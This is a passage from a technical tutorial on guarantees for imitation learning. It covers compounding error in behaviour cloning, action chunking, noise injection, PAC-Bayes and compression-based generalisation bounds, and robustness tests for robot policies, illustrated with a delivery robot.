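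Randomness doesn't remove the problem in general. For a wide class of random policies with smooth averages, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error still grows exponentially up to a ceiling of order $\varepsilon_n^{1-c}$, for some constant $c > 0$. Extra demonstrations therefore reduce this ceiling more slowly than they reduce the error on the expert's states. The result uses a measure that gives more weight to large errors, because these may be rare, as the coin-tossing example shows.

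If the dynamics may be unstable without the expert, the lower bound becomes a constant times $\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n, 1\}$ for every offline algorithm and every kind of policy, including those with memory. The proof works only if the state has enough dimensions, about 43 for a run of 100 steps.

Better data can help even then. The expert's states are *well spread* if their density varies gradually over the region they cover and few of them lie near its edge. If they are well spread, the expert keeps the system stable, and both policies are smooth, then the performance gap between plain cloning and the expert grows only in proportion to $H$. In the two-world example, a few demonstrations with $s \ne 0$ would have shown how the expert reacts to an offset. The exponential bound therefore depends on an expert too precise to provide such demonstrations, whereas most human drivers deviate slightly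 from their intended path.

### A simulation of the hard case

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on a four-dimensional version of their construction, using 8,192 demonstrations and test runs of up to 32 steps. Plain cloning with squared error did badly, and its offset in test runs grew during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

A *diffusion policy* did better. This is a neural network that produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in several stages, so it can represent a choice among very different actions. *Action chunking*, in which the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation, improved the results further. With chunks of four or eight actions, the error didn't grow exponentially.

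Random actions scored better than all the learned policies. The score measured only the offset in the dangerous direction, which stays small in a stable system if the actions do not depend on it. Random actions would be useless for imitating the expert, so their high score mainly confirms that the learned reactions caused the offset to grow.

The expert had only one way of doing the task, so diffusion policies' advantage here can't come from their ability to represent several, which is the usual justification for them. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) also rejects several popular explanations, after tests on 28 robot benchmarks. A much simpler policy that computes its action in two steps performed as well as policies based on flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models.

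### A guarantee for action chunking

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking removes the exponential growth when the dynamics are stable in open loop. They measure the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's runs from the same start, summed over all steps. For long enough chunks, this sum is at most a horizon-independent constant times the squared action error on the expert's states.

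To see why, suppose a disturbance moves the robot a distance $e$ just before it plans a chunk of $\ell$ actions. The effect of the disturbance itself fades by a factor of $\lambda^\ell$ by the end of the chunk. The robot also plans different actions because of it. The theorem assumes that the chunk is what a policy would do in some imagined world where that policy is stable, so these differences fade too. Combining the two effects with the definition of stability, the gap at the end of the chunk is at most

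$$\left(C + \frac{C^2L\,\ell}{\lambda}\right)\lambda^\ell\, e.$$

Once $\ell$ is large enough that the factor multiplying $e$ is below 1, every chunk shrinks the gap. With $C = L = 1$, this requires chunks of 3 steps for $\lambda = 0.5$, 35 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 280 for $\lambda = 0.98$. The imagined world needn't resemble the real one, but the robot must execute the whole chunk. If it plans 35 actions and replans after the first, the guarantee no longer holds.

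In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that success rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks of actions. Chunking severely hurt performance in HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure that isn't stable in open loop. They attribute the success on robot arms to a fast low-level controller that tracks the positions the policy outputs, so that the arm and controller together form a stable system for the policy to control.

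### Is stability the reason chunking works?

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the assumption directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by adding a small error to one action, replaying the remaining actions unchanged, and measuring the gap between the original and altered trajectories. Over 24 steps, the gap clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the tested states on any task and clearly grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task. In the rest, it mostly changed by less than a factor of two.

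These measurements don't refute the assumption. Goyal found that gaps usually grow quickly at first and then level off, and the constant $C$ allows for early growth. Very slow fading would also go unnoticed, since a gap that shrinks by 2% per step still has 62% of its size after 24 steps ($0.98^{24} \approx 0.62$). But with fading that slow, the formula above would require chunks of hundreds of steps, far longer than the 8 to 24 actions that these robots planned. The theorem probably explains only part of why chunking succeeds on such tasks.

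In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) looked for other causes by testing *delayed* policies, which choose one new action at every step from an observation several steps old. These policies never commit to a sequence of actions, so any benefit must come from using older observations.

| Success rate | One action from the current view | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
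|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Older observations help partly because demonstrators pause. A demonstrator may wait several steps before pulling a drawer open, and a policy that receives only the current image has no information about how long it has been waiting. Another reason is that an older observation contains less of the policy's own accumulated error. In Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half of the benefit, but choosing the delay at random at each step recovered most of it. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy acts partly like an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose errors tend to offset one another.

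They also prove bounds for dynamics in which errors needn't fade. A memoryless policy's error can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while chunks or delays of $k$ steps limit the growth to $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, that lowers the factor from about $10^{30}$ to 26 billion, which is still too large to give a useful guarantee in practice.

### Disturbing the expert on purpose

No offline algorithm can cope with all unstable systems, so the remaining option is to change the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues analyse *noise injection*, in which the robot adds a small random push to each of the expert's actions but records the action the expert intended. The labels therefore exclude the pushes, whereas the sticky joystick's recordings included the slips. The pushes also take the robot to places where the expert has to correct the robot's course.

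For a mixture of half disturbed and half undisturbed runs, they prove that the squared distance between the two runs is at most of order

$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{(squared action error on the mixture)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the pushes. The expert has to keep the system stable, and the expert, the learner and the dynamics must all be smooth. Random pushes work well because the state moves furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most information about those directions.

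The undisturbed runs also matter because random pushes shift the average path when the system is nonlinear, so disturbed runs alone may never include the expert's normal path. In the worst case, this leaves an error of order $\sigma^4$ that more data can't remove. With both kinds of run, $\sigma$ can be as large as the smoothness of the system allows.

On HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger without needing labels on the learner's own runs. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance. Noise injection also requires that the robot can be disturbed safely. Zhang and colleagues note that random disturbances may be unsuitable for very dexterous tasks. The same is true for a delivery robot beside a stairwell.

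### Rounding actions to a finite set

All the theorems on continuous actions described so far assume deterministic dynamics, though the starting state may be random. The lower bounds still apply to any larger family of problems that includes random dynamics, because that family still contains the hard cases. The guarantees for chunking, noise injection and well-spread demonstrations don't automatically carry over.

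Cao and Xie allow random dynamics in their analysis of rounded actions, which make exact agreement possible again. The function that does the rounding is called a *quantiser*, and $\varepsilon_q$ is its rounding error. If each step earns up to one point and the expert randomises, the performance gap is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q.$$

For a 100-step run, keeping the rounding term below 5 points requires $\varepsilon_q \le 0.0005$, if we ignore the hidden constant. An action that ranges from 0 to 1 would then need 1,000 equal bins.

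The bound needs a definition of stability that applies in a stochastic environment. As in the proof of Khardon's theorem, we can treat all the environment's random events as drawn before the run. Stability then requires that two runs with the same draws but slightly different actions stay close to each other.

The rounded policy must also be smooth in a probabilistic sense. For experts who randomise, two nearby states must lead to almost the same probabilities for each action. Then, if rounding moves the robot slightly off the expert's path, it will usually choose the same action it would have chosen on the path. Unrounded policies with this property also avoid exponential error. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, because a deterministic policy that varies continuously can't have the property, and a policy that adds noise to obtain it has a larger action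 error.

A deterministic expert needs a looser condition that lets nearby states lead to slightly different rounded actions, and simple bins satisfy it. For example, suppose the expert's steering changes by at most 2 degrees per centimetre and rounding changes any angle by at most half a degree. Two positions within half a centimetre of each other then have rounded angles at most 2 degrees apart. If the system is stable enough to keep the robot within that half centimetre, the term in $H^2$ disappears and the loss from rounding grows only in proportion to $H$.

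A learned quantiser may fail this condition. Its training minimises the average rounding error on the expert's actions, so it can round rare actions very badly. An error of 30 degrees on one action in a thousand adds only 0.03 degrees to the average. But small errors elsewhere can take the robot to states where it needs those rare actions all the time. Cao and Xie construct stable systems with smooth deterministic experts where this happens. With deterministic dynamics, the robot loses a fixed share of the total reward however small $\varepsilon_q$ is. With Gaussian noise in the dynamics, the share lost shrinks as $1/|\ln\varepsilon_q|$, so reducing the average rounding error from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ only halves the loss. Unlimited demonstrations wouldn't reduce the loss in either case.

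Cao and Xie also propose a remedy that doesn't need a smooth policy. The learner fits a model of the world, simulates a whole run from the real starting state, and then carries out the simulated actions without observing the states it reaches. Their bound for this method contains $H\varepsilon_q$ instead of $H^2\varepsilon_q$, which matches their lower bound and would reduce the 1,000 bins to about 10. They also state the theorem for random dynamics, where it can't hold in general. If a trolley blocks the left or right side of the corridor at random after the run has started, the expert sees it and steers around it, while a robot that follows a simulated run picks the open side only half of the time.

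## New environments and changed conditions

The guarantees so far assume that the robot works under the same conditions that produced the demonstrations. For a delivery robot, those conditions can change to different degrees. It may meet a trolley in an unfamiliar spot in a building where the expert recorded demonstrations. It may start work in a new building that its owner picked from the same customer list as the recorded ones. Or it may face conditions unlike any in the recordings, perhaps because somebody remounted its camera.

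### Ten thousand runs in one building

The Occam bound covers new arrangements of trolleys, because each run uses a newly drawn one. It can also cover new buildings if we treat the building as part of the starting state, but then each recorded run must be in a separately drawn building. With 1,479 runs in 1,479 buildings, the robot's delivery rate in a randomly drawn new building is at most 5 percentage points below the expert's. This is an average over buildings, so the robot could fail every time in one building out of 20.

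If all the runs come from one building, the bound covers only that building. Suppose 30% of buildings have doors that the robot must pull open. The recorded building has a 70% chance of having none, whether the expert records ten runs there or 10,000. For predicting performance in other buildings, 10,000 runs in one building count as one sample, while the same number spread over 50 buildings counts as 50. A policy that is perfect in 95% of buildings and useless in the rest then has an 8% chance of matching all 10,000 runs ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$), and more runs in the same 50 buildings would not reduce that chance.

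*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured this effect on real robots that poured water and put a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, trained policies on data from 1 to 32 of those places, and tested them in eight new places. Adding places improved the scores even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Using all the demonstrations from each place instead of half made little difference. On two further tasks, policies trained in many places succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new ones, though eight places give only a rough estimate of the success rate elsewhere.

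### The PAC-Bayes bound

Visiting 1,479 buildings is expensive. The *PAC-Bayes bound* can require fewer. It applies to a policy drawn at random from a learned distribution, and its penalty depends on how far that distribution has moved from a starting distribution rather than on the number of policies in the class.

Before seeing any training environments, the engineer fixes a probability distribution $P_0$ over policies, called the *prior*. After running policies in $N$ environments drawn independently from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the engineer chooses a second distribution $P$, called the *posterior*. In deployment, the robot draws a policy from $P$ for each run. The penalty term in the generalisation bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)$, which is the average of $\ln(P(\pi)/P_0(\pi))$ over policies drawn from $P$. The divergence is 0 if $P = P_0$.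 If the prior gives equal weight to 22,000 policies and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\ln 22{,}000 \approx 10$.

Let every run have a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed delivery. Write $C_S(P)$ for the average cost in the training environments and $C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)$ for the expected cost in a new one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

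For 500 environments, a divergence of 10 and $\delta = 0.01$, the logarithm is 8.4 and the margin is $\sqrt{18.4/1000} \approx 0.14$. A robot that fails in 5% of training runs would therefore fail in at most about 19% of runs in new buildings. A sharper version of the theorem bounds the KL divergence between the two failure rates by $18.4/500$, which lowers the upper limit from about 19% to about 13%.

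The prior $P_0$ must be chosen before training, like the description language in the Occam bound. Otherwise the engineer could set $P_0 = P$, which would make the divergence zero and the bound invalid. If the prior is uniform over $2^{100}$ policies and the posterior puts all its weight on one, the divergence is 69.3, the same $\ln|\Pi|$ as in the Occam bound. The divergence is smaller if the posterior spreads its weight over many good policies.

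Unlike the Occam bound, which compares the robot with the expert, this one bounds the robot's own failure rate, so the expert's policy need not be in the class. However, somebody has to run the learner in the training environments and score the results. Repeated runs in one environment make $C_S$ more accurate but don't increase $N$. With eight environments, the margin is at least 0.63 however many runs take place in each.

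### Guaranteed and measured success

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) extended a 2018 conference paper that first applied the bound to robots with complicated dynamics and rich sensors. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to drive among randomly placed cylinders. The prior gave equal weight to 50 simple steering rules, so the divergence could not exceed $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. With 100 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 82.2% and the measured rate was about 91.3%. With 10,000 environments, the guaranteed rate rose to 90.4%.

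A neural network that learned to grasp 2,000 objects had a guaranteed success rate of at least 70.6% on new objects and grasped 82.0% of them. A small drone with a guarantee of 88.6% avoided obstacles in 18 of 20 real flights. Twenty flights are too few to check that guarantee, since a drone with a true success rate of 70% could plausibly do as well.

None of these policies came from demonstrations. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, added them in two phases:

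1. A network clones varied demonstrations. Besides the camera image, it takes a short list of random numbers $z$, and different values of $z$ produce different ways of doing the task, such as gripping a mug at different points on its rim. The distribution of $z$ is the prior.
2. The network's weights stay fixed. The robot practises in a fresh set of simulated environments, and an optimiser shifts the distribution of $z$ to make the PAC-Bayes bound on the cost as low as possible. The result is the posterior.

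The bound relies only on the environments in phase 2, so the demonstrations can come from different ones. All the guarantees below use $\delta = 0.01$.

| Task | Training environments | After cloning | Guaranteed | Measured in new simulated environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
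| Driving around furniture | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

The driving task closely resembles the parcel robot's. At each of up to 100 steps, the robot moves forward, backward, left or right based on a camera image. But every environment is the same simulated home with a different table and chair in a different position. The 74.1% therefore covers new furniture in that home but not new homes.

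On a real arm, three sets of 15 trials of the easy pushing task had 12, 13 and 14 successes, so two sets fell below the guaranteed success rate of 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and differences in dynamics caused the shortfall. Chance could also explain it, because the combined rate of 39 in 45 (86.7%) is only slightly below the guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover the real arm, since it applies only to environments drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

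*Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) kept the requirement for real environments but used generative models to supply a better prior. A tutorial, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), describes two uses of PAC-Bayes bounds in later work, as certificates and as training objectives. Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *PAC-DP*, adding a PAC-Bayes penalty to the training of diffusion policies. They report higher success rates, especially with few demonstrations. Their bound applies to the network's error in removing noise from recorded actions, not to the robot's success rate. In one test they multiply the divergence by 0.0001, so the number they minimise is no longer a valid bound even on that error.

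### Two policies that agree on every recording

The PAC-Bayes bound requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the training environments. Without some link between the two, demonstrations can't support any useful bound.

Suppose that in every recorded run the parcel goes to the second door on the left, which has a green sign. One policy turns at the green sign, and another turns at the second door. Both match every recorded action, and their descriptions are about equally long. In a new building, the green sign is on the third door. The expert would deliver every parcel in this building too, but the recordings don't show whether the expert goes by the sign or the position.

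If the learner follows the sign with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$ when the expert follows the sign and with probability $p$ when the expert relies on position. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so no learner can guarantee a gap below 50 percentage points, even with unlimited demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* makes the same point about an expert who encounters entirely different states in the two environments.

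The paper addresses this by letting the robot stop and hand over control. The learner receives ordinary demonstrations from the old environment, and recordings from the new one that show the states the expert visited but not the actions it took. It keeps all the policies that are consistent with the demonstrations, chooses one to control the robot, and picks a few others as *validators*. The robot stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the chosen policy. In the new building, a robot that chooses doors by position would stop at the second door, because a validator that chooses doors by their sign would act differently there.

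A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. If $K$ validators and one further policy are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driver. The further policy therefore disagrees before all the validators with probability at most $1/(K+1)$. A result from game theory then implies that validators can be drawn at random so that this bound holds for every consistent policy, including the expert's.

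For deterministic policies, the method rarely stops in the old environment and loses little before it stops in the new one. Both guarantees need on the order of $\ln|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ runs when total costs are at most 1. For the robot, this is about 28,000 runs of each kind, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The robot could still stop in almost every run in the new building, so the guarantee limits losses before stopping but doesn't ensure that deliveries are completed.

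### Guarantees for a named set of changes

An engineer can also specify how much conditions may change and prove a bound that holds for any change within that limit. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) measures the change by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For every state and action, the distribution of the next state may change by at most $\varepsilon'$.

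Small changes of this kind add up over a run. If $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, the distribution of the expert's 100-step runs can shift by up to $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$. A policy that departed from a deterministic expert in 5% of runs before the change departs in at most 14.5% afterwards, which also limits the loss of deliveries. If $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, the shift can reach 63%, which raises the bound on departures to about 68% and makes the guarantee weak.

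Majumdar and colleagues instead limit the change in the distribution of environments, by requiring $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}'\|\mathcal{D}) \le B$ for the new distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. The new failure rate $c'$ and the old one $c$ must then satisfy

$$c'\ln\frac{c'}{c} + (1-c')\ln\frac{1-c'}{1-c} \le B.$$

In the test, the cylinders were larger on average by 41% of the robot's radius, which corresponds to a limit of $B = 0.0819$ on the change. Under this limit, a failure rate of 7% could rise to about 19%. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.0% if the environments did not change and 80.3% for any change within the limit. The measured success rate with the larger cylinders was 91.8%.

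$B$ is hard to choose. The researchers could calculate it because they had designed both distributions, but the owner of a real building usually can't. The divergence is also infinite if the new conditions include anything that had probability zero in training. For example, if green signs never appeared on third doors in training, no finite $B$ covers a building where a third door has a green sign.

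*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower problem. The world and the expert stay the same, but the recordings contain states in the wrong proportions, for example because the camera in one room records more often than the others. The paper's method, DrilDICE, trains the policy against the worst mixture of states that is close to the recorded one and that some policy could produce. A robot can't, for instance, spend half its time in a room without passing through the door. If the mixture didn't have to be one a policy could produce, the worst case could consist of a single state.

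When one room's share of the data was raised from 9% to 40% in a simulated four-room building, ordinary behavioural cloning scored 88.5 and the DrilDICE method scored 95.0, on a scale where the expert scores 100. In the worst quarter of runs, cloning scored 55.3 and DrilDICE scored 80.2. DrilDICE also had the highest average in 17 of 18 locomotion tests with rebalanced data, although most of its scores there were below 75. It has no bound for a finite number of demonstrations and doesn't cover changed dynamics or noisy experts.

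Other methods address changed dynamics. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) trains a policy for the worst dynamics in a chosen set, using demonstrations from only the original dynamics. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that even a perfect copy of the expert meets different states when the environment changes, so a certificate has to cover both this shift and the one that the learner's errors cause. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) use a cloning method to handle the learner's errors and an adaptive controller to handle changes in the environment, and demonstrate the combination on a drone that must avoid unsafe regions.

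### Tests with altered scenes

Most robot policies have no guarantee of this kind, so researchers alter the conditions and count failures. Many recent tests use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and learn mainly from demonstrations. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect at a time of a standard set of simulated tasks. Three of the ten models they tested had these success rates:

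| Model | Unchanged | Camera view | Robot's starting pose | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% |

They also found a real case in which two rules, "follow the instruction" and "do what this scene usually calls for", fitted the demonstrations equally well. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

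In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same but changed the robot's hardware and setup in 11 ways, including the camera mounting, the calibration and how fast the controller runs. They ran 881,500 simulated episodes with nine models. For the eight models they tested on every group of tasks, the average success rate fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle of five severity levels and to 50.9% at the highest.

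One of the nine was a version of OpenVLA-OFT with further training on the altered scenes from LIBERO-Plus. When the camera moved, it succeeded in 78.7% of episodes, compared with 59.0% for the ordinary version. When a calibration error rotated every movement, it succeeded about as often as the ordinary version (66.3% and 67.3%). The extra training had helped only with the kinds of change it contained. The calibration error had little effect on a model that outputs target positions instead of small displacements (96.8%, compared with 97.6% without the error), perhaps because it can keep correcting towards the target.

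Success under normal conditions doesn't imply robustness. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 100 unaltered demonstrations for each of 28 tasks. ACT, which starts without pretraining, succeeded more often than $\pi_{0.5}$ in unaltered scenes (29.2% against 21.2% on single-arm tasks). But visual changes reduced ACT's success by an average of 29%, and $\pi_{0.5}$'s by only 8%. Both models usually failed at these tasks even without the changes, so the comparison is less informative about policies good enough to deploy.

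They also repeated five tasks on a real arm with ACT. Simulation predicted the absolute success rates poorly ($R^2 = 0.49$). It was better at predicting the share of normal success that remained after each change, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points.

These percentages depend on the changes that the testers chose. When the camera was moved, $\pi_0$ had a success rate of 15.8% in LIBERO-Plus but 57.5% in LIBERO-RIG, where the severity levels start with very small shifts. An engineer who expects cameras to slip by up to 10 degrees can draw the angle at random from that range for each training environment. These slips then become part of $\mathcal{D}$, and the PAC-Bayes bound covers them as long as slips in deployment follow the same distribution.

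## Computing a bound for a neural network policy

A neural network with a million weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 million bits to write down, compared with 100 for each of the delivery robot's policies. The Occam bound then requires about 220 million matching runs for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With 1,479 runs, the same formula limits the loss in delivery rate to about 7,500, which is uninformative because the loss can't be more than 1.

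A bound like this is *vacuous*, meaning that it would have been true without any data. A lower bound on a success rate is vacuous if it is zero or less. For a language model that predicts the next token from $V$ possibilities, researchers usually set the threshold for an upper bound on the error rate at $1 - 1/V$, the error rate of random guessing. A vacuous bound is not evidence against the policy, since the network may perform very well even though the proof is too crude to show it.

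Training fewer parameters doesn't automatically give a useful bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that bounds can be vacuous even if an engineer keeps a language model's weights fixed and only searches for a better prompt, because the number of possible prompts is also enormous. To get a useful bound, the engineer can either find a much shorter description of what was learned or test the finished policy on new runs.

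### Counting only the compressed bits

In the Occam argument, the penalty for a network depends on the length of its description, so a network with a million weights has a small penalty if a code fixed before training can describe it in a few hundred bits. Computing the bound takes four steps.

1. Restrict the update. Choose a starting network with weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$ before seeing the demonstrations. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers $w$, and the final weights are $\theta_0 + Pw$.
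2. Quantise. Round each number in $w$ to one of a few levels.
3. Encode. Write down the levels and the list of rounded numbers, with shorter codewords for the more common levels. Call the total length $C$ bits.
4. Add the penalty for $C$ bits to the error on the training data.

Let $\hat\rho$ be the share of $n$ recorded runs in which the policy departs from a deterministic expert at least once, and $\rho$ the probability that it does so in a new run. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

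$$\rho \le \hat\rho + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $2\ln C$ accounts for marking where the description ends. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses the general form of this inequality, which holds for any bounded loss on independent samples. If the policy matches every recorded run, the Occam bound is usually much tighter, because it has no square root.

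Suppose the robot's engineer adjusts 50 numbers and rounds each to one of four levels. Recording the level of each number takes 100 bits, and the four level values take 16 bits each, so $C = 164$. The million frozen weights add nothing to $C$. With $\delta = 0.01$, about 2,570 demonstrations are enough for a gap of at most 0.05 if the policy matches all of them. If it departs from the expert in 2% of recorded runs, about 25,700 demonstrations guarantee that it departs in at most 7% of new ones. Whether 50 adjustable numbers are enough to copy the expert depends mostly on how good the starting network is.

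### Earlier bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, treating each document as one independent sample. To make the models' descriptions short enough, they restricted training so heavily that the models wrote ungrammatical text. For text sequences drawn from a fixed data set, their best bound on next-token prediction error was 96.17%, which is better than random guessing among tens of thousands of tokens but too weak to be useful.

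Seven months later, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points. This gave them far more data points, so they could use ordinary models such as LLaMA2-70B and simply round the weights. At 2 bits each, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, but with 1.2 trillion training tokens the square root in the bound is only about 0.2. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports still shorter descriptions, with a certified gap of 0.26 nats (units of log loss) for a model with 247 million parameters.

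Counting tokens limits the 2024 theorem to new next tokens in contexts that were already in the training data. An equivalent bound for a robot trained by behavioural cloning would cover its errors in situations the expert had already met, but not in situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to.

### The 2026 bounds for reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) extends compression bounds from single predictions to the success rate of complete answers. The models it covers attempt tasks, a program checks their answers, and training makes answers that pass the check more likely.

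A teacher model learns from the checker, without demonstrations. A smaller set of parameters, called the student, then learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation rather than behaviour cloning.

A language model picks tokens at random, so its performance on a task depends partly on luck. Zhu and colleagues use the *Gumbel-max trick* to separate this luck from the policy. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. The trick adds independent random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the probability the model assigns to it. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so we can treat it as drawn in advance. The answer is then a fixed function of the task, the noise and the policy, and we can use the union bound to compare all policies on the same tasks and noise.

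Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the average score over $n$ independent training tasks with $k$ answers to each, and let scores span a range of $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ with a description of $C$ bits satisfies

$$J(\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi) - R\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Sampling more answers per task shrinks only the $1/\sqrt k$ term, because the rest of the penalty comes from the limited number of tasks. Ren and colleagues make a similar allowance for sampling error in their PAC-Bayes bound for robots, because they can try only finitely many policies from the learned distribution.

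Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The student has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. They rounded these to five levels and compressed the result to less than a kilobyte. Because they had tried ten different numbers of levels, they added 4 bits to record which one they chose. They estimated accuracy from 4,096 of the training tasks with 64 answers each, which adds 2.2 percentage points to the penalty. With $\delta = 0.05$, the published description lengths give these penalties:

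| Tasks | Number of training tasks | Description in bits | Total penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy. On the task of turning questions into SQL database queries, the original model scored 0.04, the student scored 0.64, and the guarantee was 0.56. The appendix that reports these figures labels them accuracies but introduces them as a bound on the training reward, which also penalises malformed queries. This may be why the guarantee is 8 points below the student's score instead of 6. Some of the large improvement over the original model may come from learning the strict answer format that the checker required.

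The compressed students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and the guarantee covers only the students. Training the same few numbers with the checker, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15 points on average.

The bound also assumes that the 4 billion original weights are independent of the training data, which outsiders can't easily check. Those weights add no bits because they were fixed before this training began. But several of the data sets are public, and if the original model had already trained on the same tasks, the proof would not apply.

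### Random environments and cloned policies

When a model acts over several steps, its environment may also behave randomly. The formula still holds if we can write each response of the environment as a fixed function of the history, the action and some noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the policy. For the delivery robot, this noise would determine where people leave trolleys and when they lock doors. Any environment with fixed transition probabilities can be described this way, so the more restrictive condition is that those probabilities stay the same in deployment. Zhu and colleagues exclude online services that change over time. A building where staff gradually learn to keep out of the robot's way would also violate the condition. All four of their experiments used deterministic environments, so they have not tested this extension.

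The bound also holds for cloned policies because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy was found. An engineer could clone an expert, compress the network, run it from $n$ independently drawn starting situations and score the results. The formula would then bound the robot's success rate. If running the robot is too risky, the engineer can instead use the bound on $\rho$, which uses only the recorded demonstrations but assumes a deterministic expert with the same observations as the robot.

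Obtaining as much data would be harder, because recording half a million deliveries takes much more work than checking half a million mathematics answers by computer. Even the shortest student description, 3,426 bits, would require about 47,900 demonstrations for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and the policy would have to match all of them.

### Testing a frozen policy

Testing a trained policy gives a bound on its failure rate that does not depend on the size of the network. The tester freezes the policy, tries it in fresh independent runs, and counts the failures. If the true failure rate were 5% or more, the chance of 90 successes in 90 runs would be at most $0.95^{90} \approx 0.0099$. Observing 90 runs without a failure therefore shows, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

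If some runs fail, the *Clopper–Pearson bound* gives an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit is the rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur with probability $\delta$. One failure in 90 runs gives a limit of about 7%. To get a limit below 5%, the tester would have had to plan 130 runs and see only one failure, or plan 165 and see only two.

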